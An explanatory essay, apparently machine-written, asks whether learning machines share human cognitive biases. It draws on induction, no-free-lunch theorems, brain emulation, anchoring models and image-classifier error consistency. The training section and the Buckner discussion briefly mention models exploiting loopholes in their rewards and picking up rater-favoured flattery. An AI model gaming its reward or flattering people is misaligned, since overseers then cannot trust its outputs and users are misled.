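# Does machine learning inherit the shortcomings of human thought?

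## The argument that machines share the limits of human thought

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Most of the artificial intelligence now in use works this way, including chatbots. People learn from examples too, and since the 1970s psychologists have catalogued the mistakes they make in doing so. People see patterns in noise, and they judge a detailed story more probable than the same story with one detail removed. Must a machine that learns from examples make the same mistakes?

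One argument for answering yes runs like this:

1. Thinking is information processing, and it does not depend on its substrate, the physical stuff (neurons, chips) that carries it out.
2. Machine learning uses the same method as people do: it generalises from finite experience and corrects its errors.
3. Human shortcomings come from that method and not from the tissue.
4. So machines that learn will share human shortcomings.

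"Method" here means the procedure by which a system learns and reasons, described apart from its substrate. The four lines reconstruct a view that appears in several forms, and no single author has proved them as a theorem. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, is pessimistic about machines and argues mainly that data caps intelligence "no matter its substrate". Another forum piece, *Why do people think humans are stupid*, contains a version that is optimistic about people, in which they are already universal learners who mainly lack working memory and can extend it with pen and paper. Both deny that there is a deep gap between machines and people.

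### Deutsch on range, Cannell on learning

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, gives the most ambitious defence of the premise about substrate. He argued to Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *David Deutsch* that human brains are Turing-complete, meaning they could run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a machine capable of every type of human thinking), could therefore understand only the same things that a person could. The two would differ only in speed and memory, and people could use the machine's own hardware to catch up.

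Deutsch used a thought experiment to argue that no concept needs special hardware. Suppose somebody is born without the part of the brain responsible for love or mathematical insight. That part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send would do the same job, so Deutsch concluded that the missing part was itself just a computer. Patel doubted that people can expand their speed and memory so easily, and he asked about the 21 to 24 per cent of Americans who could not total a bank deposit slip in a national literacy survey. Deutsch attributed this to software, meaning what a person's culture and wishes have led them to learn.

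Deutsch holds that people face no limit on the programs they can run "apart from speed and memory capacity". A forum reply to his position objects that quantitative limits can amount to qualitative ones. Finite memory limits which theories a mind can entertain at all, and someone who works through an enormous calculation in a notebook, correctly and step by step, may finish it without understanding the result. This objection seems right as far as it goes, but it has limited bearing on the argument, because Deutsch's thesis concerns what a mind could eventually understand, and two minds that could eventually understand the same things can still make quite different mistakes in the meantime.

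Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* better supports the claim that machines use the human method. It describes the brain as almost entirely a general learning system. He proposes that the genome supplies the learning machinery, the reward circuitry, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that experience supplies the rest. He argues against the theory of evolved modularity, which holds that evolution stocked the mind with specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. Among his best evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' retinas into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed the feature detectors characteristic of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than with a normal visual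 cortex.

The first critical comment under the essay pointed out that brain regions specialise in much the same places in everybody, and that damage to one of them can leave a person unable to recognise faces. It added that nobody has clear evidence that the brain uses anything like backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in an artificial network contributed to an error. Cannell replied that the rewiring results were decisive, at least for the cortex.

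Even if Cannell is right, it is not clear that his account helps the argument. He predicts that AGI could resemble human minds, since engineers would build it from similar learning algorithms and train it on the same general data. Yet he explains most cognitive biases (systematic departures of judgement from a norm of logic, probability or consistency) as "learning biases", signs of mental procedures that people have lacked the time, energy or motivation to learn. A machine with more time to learn could therefore lack them. He also insists that the data is what matters in the end, so the likeness would depend on what engineers train the machine on. And he accepts the objection made to Deutsch in the forum reply, that a small universal learner is in theory as general as one the size of a planet, but in practice differences of quantity "can become effectively qualitative".

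### Why every learner needs a bias

People and machines do share one problem, which David Hume described in 1739. Bread has nourished people so far, but what justifies expecting the next loaf to do the same? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as follows. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot establish this, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Nor can we establish it from experience, because arguing that nature will stay uniform because it has been so far assumes the very thing in question. Hume concluded that people make the inference out of custom or habit.

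Computer scientists have a name for whatever fills Hume's gap. An inductive bias is anything, other than the data, that leads a learner to one conclusion instead of another. Take two switches and a lamp, and suppose that a learner has seen three of the four possible settings:

| Switch A | Switch B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| up | down | on |
| down | up | on |
| up | up | not yet seen |

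Two rules fit the three observations equally well. The lamp may be on when at least one switch is up, or on when exactly one is up. Somebody who grew up with two switches on the staircase will probably guess "exactly one", and a program built to prefer rules in which more input gives more output will guess "at least one". Both guesses rely on an assumption that did not come from the data.

The same counting works for every possible lamp. Four settings allow 2⁴ = 16 ways of wiring it, and observing three of them leaves two of the 16 possible. Any guess about the fourth setting is right in one of those two and wrong in the other. So every learner, whatever its method, is right about the unseen setting in exactly 8 of the 16 cases.

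In the 1990s David Wolpert proved general results of this kind, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a simple example. Each morning for three days, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Its average error rate across the histories is therefore one half, the same as for random guessing.

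Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue persuasively that Wolpert overstated his result when he concluded, roughly, that no way of learning is better than any other. His average gives equal weight to every logically possible world, which is like settling each unseen case with a fair coin, so it assumes from the start that there is nothing to learn. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly replies that induction provably works if the world has some structure and the learner prefers the simplest theory that fits. A more modest claim still holds, which is that no procedure using data alone does well in every world. Each procedure therefore needs an inductive bias, and its success depends on whether that bias suits the world. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses this as an inner product, a measure of how well two lists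 of numbers line up. Roughly, one list describes which patterns the world is likely to present, and the other describes which patterns the learner favours.

The theorems prove that machines are fallible, but not that they fail in the same way people do. In the lamp example, the learner that guesses "on" and the learner that guesses "off" are each wrong in half the possible cases, but never in the same one. A research brief from the Santa Fe Institute explains that one algorithm can also be slightly better than another in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest. A machine could therefore outperform people in nearly every situation that anyone cares about without contradicting the theorems.

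Whether machines have human-like biases is then an empirical question. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes the amount of text they need as a sign that they do not. A person learns a language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need orders of magnitude more. But the paper also notes that these models appear able to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt and to reason by analogy at a human level. Perhaps training gives them some of the biases they lacked at the start.

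The premise about method looks thin in this light. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, a philosopher's book on what the old quarrel over innate ideas has to do with neural networks, discusses a formula by the psychologist Gary Marcus:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for the formats in which a mind represents things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. Marcus used the formula to accuse empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, of setting *r* and *k* to zero. Buckner objects that hardly any empiricist ever did, since a mind with no structure at all would learn nothing. In the present argument, "the same method" covers *a* at best, and the other three can differ. It is doubtful that even *a* is the same. *The New Associationism* (2026) grants that people and machines face recognisably similar learning tasks, such as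 using language or playing chess, but points out that the machines use far more data and learning algorithms with no known biological implementation.

### Three kinds of shortcoming

"Shortcomings", in the conclusion of the argument, covers faults with quite different origins.

Some shortcomings of human thought are limits shared by any learner with finite data and finite computation. Suppose that a pollster approaches 100 people, that 60 answer, and that 45 of the 60 say yes. The true share of yes among all 100 could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent, and no amount of computing on the 60 answers will narrow that range. Narrowing it requires an assumption, usually that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that machines of the present type will do no better than people at finding credible assumptions,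 and warns that very rich data may persuade analysts that the problem has gone away. Unlike the range, which is arithmetic, this prediction is a judgement about current systems, and the paper leaves open that a new paradigm might overturn it. If all human shortcomings were shared limits, machines would have them too, whether or not they learn as humans do.

An inherited flaw is one that a machine acquires by learning from human text, examples or ratings. Such a flaw does make the machine resemble people, but for a reason that is not part of the argument. Even a prejudice caused entirely by hormones and evolutionary history could reach a machine through the sentences that prejudiced people wrote. So the conclusion can be true of an inherited flaw even if the premise that human shortcomings come from the method is false. How much machines inherit is unsettled, and *On Benchmarking Human-Like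 Intelligence in Machines* (2025) describes the evidence on human-like error patterns as mixed. Some researchers have found that the subject matter of a logic problem sways language models much as it sways people, while others have found that models do not acquire certain human errors at all.

Machine-specific flaws, which people lack, come from a machine's architecture, training objective or training data. Each one counts against the premise that machines use the same method as people. The conclusion could still be true, since a machine could have every human flaw as well as its own. But the argument would then predict only some of the ways machines fail.

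A single wrong answer is rarely enough to identify its cause, and it may not reflect a lack of ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes this point with the conjunction fallacy, the habit of rating "A and B" as more probable than "A" alone. Psychologists conclude that people use a shortcut in certain contexts, not that they are incapable of reasoning about conjunctions, and the paper suggests reading some failures of language models in the same way.

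### The training of a language model

Inherited flaws enter a language model through training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure penalises it by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Backpropagation turns the penalty into small changes to the network's connections, and the cycle repeats over an enormous amount of text. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so where people usually write a misconception, the model lowers its penalty by predicting that misconception.

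Fine-tuning is further training that shapes the behaviour of a pretrained model. Developers train the model on example answers, often written by people, using much less data than in pretraining. A model that would have followed a question with more questions learns to answer it instead. It can also pick up the tone, caution and blind spots of whoever wrote the examples.

Language models can learn from human ratings without example answers. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and say which they prefer. Developers then train a second network to give each answer a score *r* such that the probability of a rater preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. If raters favour flattery or a confident tone, the model inherits that preference. The model can also pick up quirks of the scoring network that no rater shares, and these flaws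 come from the machine rather than from people.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Its reasoning effort is the amount of computation it uses on those steps. Developers commonly give it mathematics or coding problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce the steps that led to correct answers. Because the program checks only the final answer, the steps need not be ones a person would take.

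### Speed, scale and the pattern of errors

People who reject the argument usually begin by pointing out that machines can think faster than humans. Deutsch concedes this but thinks it unimportant. Speed matters, however, because the argument attributes human shortcomings only to the method of thinking and the brain tissue that carries it out, and omits limited resources. A person may err because they had only four seconds to decide. The psychologist Tom Griffiths explains much of what is distinctive in human intelligence by limits on time, computation and communication. A machine that used the human method with more time and computation could avoid errors of that kind. It would do no better in the pollster's case, where the answers are missing and more thought cannot recover them.

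Scale is a separate limit from speed. The 2011 essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* observes that skull size and metabolism constrain the brain, while engineers could build a machine as large as a building or a city. The essay also predicted that machines would be more rational because designers could build them around approximations of ideal probabilistic reasoning, but that prediction has dated, since language models get their reasoning largely from human text. Machines can also exceed people in the scale of their experience. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) suggests that a model exposed to far more language than any person may find statistical patterns that play no role in human thought. In that case, extra data would make the model both more accurate and less like a person.

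The strongest objection to this conclusion is that two systems can make equally many mistakes but make them in different places. Researchers measure the overlap in mistakes as error consistency, which is how much more often two decision makers err on the same items than would be expected from their accuracies alone. A human checker will tend to catch mistakes that people do not make and miss those that they do.

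Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that algorithms and human minds differ greatly and that likening one to the other hides this. He called neural networks brittle, inefficient and myopic. One network labelled a panda a gibbon after researchers changed the image's pixels too slightly for anyone to see, and swapping a woman's mouth and eye did not disrupt another network's classification. These examples come from the image classifiers of the time, and his remark that most networks cannot learn from a single instance is hard to reconcile with what language models have since done with a few examples in a prompt. His practical warning has held up better. Accuracy in human experts usually comes with trustworthiness and responsibility, so when a machine matches their accuracy, people assume it has the other two qualities as well.

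Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns of the opposite mistake, which he calls anthropofabulation. This means holding machines to a standard based on an inflated picture of human competence. Critics complain that networks need too much data, misclassify doctored images, cannot explain their decisions and exploit loopholes in their rewards. Buckner replies that people have versions of all four faults. He estimates that an infant's ten minutes with a new toy, which most people would count as one example, provide tens of thousands of training examples. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and the brain replays its memories many times in sleep.

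This does little to rescue the argument, and Buckner does not claim otherwise. He sets out to remove bad evidence that people and machines differ, which does not show that they are deeply similar. He also leaves language out of his paper, so the gap between 100 million words and a language model's training data remains. He does establish that many comparisons have been unfair in a way that animal psychologists would recognise. They used to test children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas, with strangers. Similarly, image classifiers had to pick a label from a fixed list even for meaningless patterns, while people were free to call the picture nonsense. When Zhou and Firestone required people to choose from the same list, the people could predict the machine's labels with high accuracy.

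## A human mind on faster hardware

Comparing a person with an exact computer copy of their brain would be fair by construction. The copy is also the best case for the argument that machines share human shortcomings. That argument assumes that machines use the human method of thinking, which is doubtful for a network trained on text but true by definition for the copy. If human errors come from that method, the copy should make all of them.

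*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how engineers might make such a copy. They would scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its structure, and run the model on hardware powerful enough for it to behave essentially as the original does. Sandberg and Bostrom call this an emulation rather than a simulation because it reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outward behaviour. The copy need not match the original thought for thought, since brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, and two copies would diverge. The emulation succeeds if it does what the original might have done under the same noise, "possibly with a speed difference".

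Engineers could do all this without understanding how intelligence works. They would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They could therefore copy a flaw in somebody's reasoning without knowing it was there, and would not know which connections to change to remove it.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom called their 2008 roadmap a speculative first draft, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes the idea, is revising it because so much has changed since then. Emulation is still useful as a thought experiment because it holds the method fixed and lets everything else vary.

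### Faster, rested and copied

If the emulation ran a thousand times faster than the original brain, it would do a thousand years of thinking each year. Bostrom calls a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster, a "speed superintelligence". Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that even a 10 per cent speed advantage would give a mind more than an extra month of thought each year.

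That figure is assumed, and it might be hard to reach. Under Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, *n* processors speed up a program by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of its work that can run in parallel. If 99 per cent of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make the program only 91 times faster.

Fatigue is easier to deal with. Sotala describes a proposal to copy an emulated person while they are rested and motivated, run the copy until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved state. Mistakes due to tiredness or boredom would mostly disappear. But each restart also erases what the copy learned, so the method suits routine work better than research. Editing the emulated brain so that it doesn't tire would avoid this, but that requires an understanding of how the brain works, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

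On a literal reading of the definition, speed alone does not change the errors. An emulation that does what the original person would have done, but a thousand times faster, makes the same mistakes. It makes fewer only if the emulated person uses the extra time to think for longer and longer thinking would have helped the original.

### Three human limitations

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes human limits on time, computation and communication. Considering each in turn can help show where faster hardware would help.

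People have to learn from limited data, because even the longest life contains less than a million hours of experience. The length of a life also determines how long it is worth exploring before using what one knows. Somebody who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn. So people need inductive biases that already point towards the right answer. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplied them, as a kind of earlier training on a larger data set. Developers of machine learning systems can often collect more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion pieces of text, which Griffiths compares to somebody talking without a break for more than 5,000 years.

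Human computation is limited because each person has one brain with a fixed capacity. People cope by dividing problems into subgoals and reusing partial solutions. Griffiths's example is the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, which never takes more than 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and use intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first. Griffiths argues that with enough computation, nobody would need subgoals, because they could plan all the way to the end.

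Human communication is limited because people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths explains language, teaching, writing and scientific journals as ways to work around this limit. Machines need these less because engineers can copy what one system has learned directly into another. He adds that a system's destruction might not be so bad if it could first send its data to another copy of itself.

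He accepts that machines can face these limits too. A driverless car must decide quickly, and a physicist's software may have very little data. He expects the machines most like people to be those that face all three limits at once, such as an autonomous space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth.

The emulation escapes only some of this. It gets more time to think but not much more experience, because the outside world still runs at the same speed. For an emulated agronomist, a four-month crop trial would last more than 300 years. The agronomist could read every existing paper on wheat in the meantime, but could still hold only as many things in mind at once as before. Copying relaxes the limit on communication, but only at the moment of copying. If one copy then studies law and another studies medicine, they have to explain what they learn to each other in words. Sotala discusses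 merging minds and exchanging skills as modules, but acknowledges that these advantages depend on how well people can understand and modify a mind.

### Anchoring as a rational error

Some human errors may be worth accepting for the sake of speed. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the idea of resource rationality, which means making the best use of limited time and computation, to human cognition generally. A resource-rational thinker continues as long as the next step is expected to improve the result enough to justify the time and computation it takes, then stops, even if some error remains. Griffiths uses this to explain why people disappoint psychologists, who see the errors, and impress computer scientists, who see how many different problems people solve with so little computation.

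The best worked-out example is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to the first number that comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the actual percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had landed on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start at the anchor and adjust too little.

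Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, asked how far a rational thinker would adjust. In their model, the thinker repeatedly considers a small random change to the current estimate. The thinker accepts any change that makes the estimate more probable given their beliefs, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, though less often the worse it is. Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, to approximate probabilities they cannot calculate directly. After enough steps the starting point, or anchor, no longer matters. Until then the estimate is biased towards it, and Lieder and colleagues show that an upper bound on this bias shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

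A simplified form of the model makes the trade-off easy to calculate. It treats that upper limit as the actual bias and ignores random scatter. Let *b* be the distance from the anchor to the answer that the thinker's beliefs support, *r* the fraction of the bias that survives each step, and *c* the cost of a step. The total cost of stopping after *n* steps is then

b·rⁿ + c·n

The first term falls with every step and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is lowest when the remaining bias b·rⁿ equals c/|ln r|.

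One question in an experiment that Lieder and colleagues modelled was how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. Suppose someone starts from the Earth's 365 days, would reach 465 days if they fully thought through everything they believe about planets, and removes a tenth of the remaining bias with each step. Then *b* is 100 and *r* is 0.9. In the first row of the table, the penalty for each step is the same as for being one day out. In the second row, it is a thousandth of that.

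| Cost of a step | Steps before stopping | Remaining bias | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 22 | 9.5 days | 455.5 days |
| 0.001 | about 88 | 0.0095 days | 464.99 days |

The person who thinks a thousand times faster takes four times as many steps and ends up with a thousandth of the bias. They also finish first, because their 88 steps take less time than a tenth of one ordinary step. Both people use the same method and stop when it is rational to, but one has an obvious anchoring bias and the other has a bias that no experiment would detect.

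This assumes that a faster mind gives up less for each step of thinking, measured by what else it could have done with the time. An emulation working among ordinary people has time to spare. But one competing with other emulations running at the same speed might value each subjective minute as much as the person it was copied from did. In that case, *c* stays at 1 and the bias stays at nine and a half days.

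### How good is the evidence?

Lieder and colleagues fitted their full model to an earlier experiment in which 54 people answered six such questions, including one about the freezing point of vodka. The model's predictions correlated with people's average adjustments at 0.95, with only one number, the relative penalty for a step, fitted to the answers. A correlation over six points can easily be high, so a second experiment gives better support. Some participants had to remember a string of eight letters while estimating, and they adjusted less. The penalty for a step that best fitted their answers was 0.31, compared with 0.18 for people who had nothing to remember. In most of the conditions that Lieder and colleagues examined, the ideal number of steps was about ten or fewer, so a rational thinker would usually stop while still biased.

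The theory would explain very little if it could account for any error by choosing a suitable penalty afterwards. To guard against this, Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and a fourth colleague ran two experiments in which they set the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they had generated the anchor or the experimenter had provided it. This suggests that people change how long they think when the penalty for taking time changes. An emulated person might do the same, but if their habits came from a slow brain, they might need a while to notice that thinking now took less time.

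The wheel of fortune is a harder case because the experimenter supplies the anchor. Lieder and colleagues (2017) report in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that paying people for accuracy reduces the bias when they came up with the anchor themselves, but usually has not when an experimenter supplied it. Some psychologists conclude that a supplied number works differently, by bringing to mind facts that agree with it. If they are right, extra steps would not remove the bias, because the thinker is already weighing a skewed selection of facts. Lieder and colleagues reply that one model can account for ten known features of anchoring, including this one. They cite experiments by Simmons and others in which payment did increase adjustment from supplied anchors, provided that people knew which way to adjust. This seems to justify some confidence in the resource-rational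 account, but not enough to predict that a sped-up person would be immune to the wheel.

The simplified formula lets the thinker choose a new number of steps for each question, so the remaining bias doesn't depend on how far away the anchor was, but in real experiments the bias at first grows with that distance. The 2017 model accounts for this by assuming that people settle on a number of steps that works well on average.

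### Problems that speed barely touches

Estimation responds so well to speed because each step removes a fixed share of the error. In other problems, each further improvement multiplies the work required. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (counting each player's turn as one) means examining 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences. Looking six moves ahead means examining 1.8 billion. A thousand times more computation therefore adds only about two moves (ln 1000/ln 35 = 1.94). Chess programs save work by skipping lines that a competent opponent would never allow, which in the best case doubles the gain to about four moves.

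People instead look at a few promising moves and ignore the rest. Somebody who considers three moves in each position would gain about six moves of depth from the same speed-up. But the player chooses those three by judgement, and a player who overlooks the winning move will not find it by searching deeper among the others. The emulation could not examine every continuation either. The economist Herbert Simon put the number of possible continuations in chess at about 10¹²⁰, and a thousandfold speed-up is equivalent to reducing that to 10¹¹⁷.

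The same thing happens with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. A computer that can just manage to try every route through 20 cities could manage 22 if it were a thousand times faster. Better algorithms solve much larger maps exactly by using a different method. Sotala cites a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, according to which performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

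An emulated mathematician could use their thousand years to invent better algorithms, as people did between 1988 and 2003, which is a real benefit of speed. But an ordinary program would then solve the planning problem, and the original person could run that program too.

### What more thinking cannot supply

Sometimes the data do not contain the answer, as with the people who did not respond to the pollster. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, uses the term "maximum inference" for everything that follows from some data, and distinguishes it from what anybody infers in practice, which is usually much less.

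The essayist disputes a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The essayist objects that three frames fit an enormous number of possible universes. This is a good reason to doubt that the machine could know relativity was true, but it is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's claim, which was only that the machine would be considering it. The essayist also argues that even if the frames contained enough information, the machine would have to build the theory in stages, and could skip a stage only if it already had the relevant knowledge from somewhere else.

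An emulation of an educated adult does start with that knowledge. It also gains most where the essay finds the largest gap, between what the data imply and what people have had time to work out. The scientific literature probably has many unnoticed consequences, and a mind with a thousand years to read it could find some of them. But it could not reduce uncertainty that comes from the measurements themselves. If a single reading from a scale is typically off by 10 grams, the average of 100 independent readings is typically off by about 1 gram. Reducing that error to a tenth of a gram takes 10,000 readings, and thinking longer about the first 100 doesn't change that.

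More thinking does not correct a mistaken belief, just as more readings do not correct a scale that always shows 2 kilograms too much. In the anchoring model, bias is an answer's distance from what the thinker's own beliefs imply, not from the truth. Mars takes 687 days to orbit the sun. The ordinary thinker in the example stops at 455.5 days and the emulation at 464.99, so a thousandfold speed-up removes about nine and a half days from an error of more than 230. Averaging the answers of many copies would not help either, because they all hold the same belief.

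Some errors might even get worse with more time to think. Sotala separates biases due to limited computation from socially motivated ones. He cites a theory that people evolved to hold beliefs that benefit them socially, such as overconfidence in their own success, which helps to attract allies, and that they often use reasoning to defend a first emotional reaction instead of testing it. An emulation of such a person would have a thousand times longer to think of defences. This is conjecture, but it shows why one cannot assume that more effort would correct every human bias. Researchers can now test that assumption on language models by varying the models' reasoning effort.

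Even in its purest case, then, the argument establishes less than it is meant to. Using "the same method" makes an emulation liable to the same kinds of error, but the errors can become too small to matter. On the website Edge, Griffiths imagines a superintelligent system trying to work out what people want, and warns that it should not mistake their failure to cure cancer for a lack of interest. People watching a sped-up emulation could make the opposite mistake. They might see thousands of unhurried estimates with no sign of anchoring and decide that the emulation had lost the bias, only for it to reappear when an urgent deadline made time scarce again.

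## Image recognition: do people and networks err on the same pictures?

An emulation uses the human method by definition. Researchers have to infer an image-recognition network's method from its answers, and they can learn little from its accuracy. Two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different procedures. A person and a network can each recognise 90 per cent of a set of pictures and miss a different 10 per cent. If they use the same method, though, they should at least have trouble with the same pictures.

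### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested this with error consistency, which they calculate using Cohen's kappa, a formula that social scientists already used to compare people's answers to questionnaires. Two observers agree on a picture if both name it correctly or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

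Expected agreement is what two observers with unrelated mistakes would reach by chance. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*, it equals *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Suppose that Anna and Ben each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and that they agree on 80 of them:

| | Both right | Only Anna right | Only Ben right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
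| Observed | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

So κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A score of 1 means two observers err on exactly the same pictures, 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance, and a negative score means they tend to err on different pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other to produce their overlap. Ben's results look as if he copied Anna on 37.5 per cent of the pictures and worked independently on the rest.

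The score is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. An observer who is right 90 per cent of the time and one who is right 60 per cent of the time can agree on at most 70 per cent of pictures, which limits κ to 0.29. If one of them makes no mistakes, κ is 0 whatever the other does. A high score doesn't prove that two observers use the same method, since different methods can fail on the same pictures. A low score between observers of similar accuracy is therefore more informative, and it counts against the premise that machines use the human method.

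### Networks that agree with each other

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, which scan a picture for small local patterns and combine them into larger ones. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The networks had 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers averaged each network's probabilities for all the breeds of dog, for example, to get its probability for "dog".

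Ordinary photographs reveal little, because people and networks both got about 96 per cent of them right. The main tests used altered pictures, with ten people in each test. There were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The cue conflict pictures gave these scores:

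| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| AlexNet, a network from 2012, and people | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50, a standard network, and people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a brain-inspired network with loops that process a picture repeatedly. Its designers called it the best current model of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Yet it made almost the same mistakes as ResNet-50, which has no such loops, and its mistakes were no more like people's than those of a network from 2012.

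In all three tests with altered pictures, networks agreed with each other more than people did. The highest agreement score, 0.793, was between two networks from different design families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use one network to catch another's mistakes. More accurate networks made errors that were more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue conflict pictures.

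Networks may err differently from people because they learn from labels, whereas children don't learn to see from a million labelled photographs. A self-supervised network learns without labels, for instance by learning to recognise a photograph after cropping or a change of colour. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight such networks with 24 ordinary ones. For the self-supervised networks, they used labels only to train a simple final layer that turned what the network had learned into category names. The self-supervised networks made mistakes on the same pictures as the ordinary ones, and neither group erred like people, who agreed with one another at a mean κ of 0.32.

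People and networks also made different kinds of errors. As the pictures got noisier, people spread their wrong guesses fairly evenly over the categories. ResNet-50 increasingly labeled every picture "knife", and three self-supervised networks did the same with "clock".

Part of the gap between people and networks may come from the measure. People's accuracies are closer to each other than to those of networks, so κ between people can be higher. In the silhouette test, people averaged 75 per cent and networks 54 per cent, which limits κ between the two to 0.56. That limit could lower a network's score, but not to near zero. The samples are also small. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a single κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures. They reanalysed a later, larger set of comparisons and concluded that the gap between people and machines is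 probably real, but that many reported differences between networks are not statistically significant.

### Image generators as classifiers

Networks have since come closer to making the same errors as people, and some of the closest were not built to classify pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) turned three programs that draw pictures from text into classifiers. With Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the classifier adds random noise to a test picture and has the program reconstruct it once for each category, following prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog". It repeats this with different amounts of noise and chooses the category whose reconstructions are closest to the original. The third program, Parti, can calculate directly how probable the picture is under each prompt.

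Jaini and colleagues tested the programs on 17 sets of altered pictures, for which 90 people had given 85,120 answers. The scores below are averages over all 17 sets, which is why ResNet-50 does better here than on cue conflict pictures alone. "Shape bias" is the share sorted by shape among the cue conflict pictures that a classifier sorts by either shape or texture. People average 96 per cent.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | κ with people |
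|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| CLIP, with 80 prompts | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

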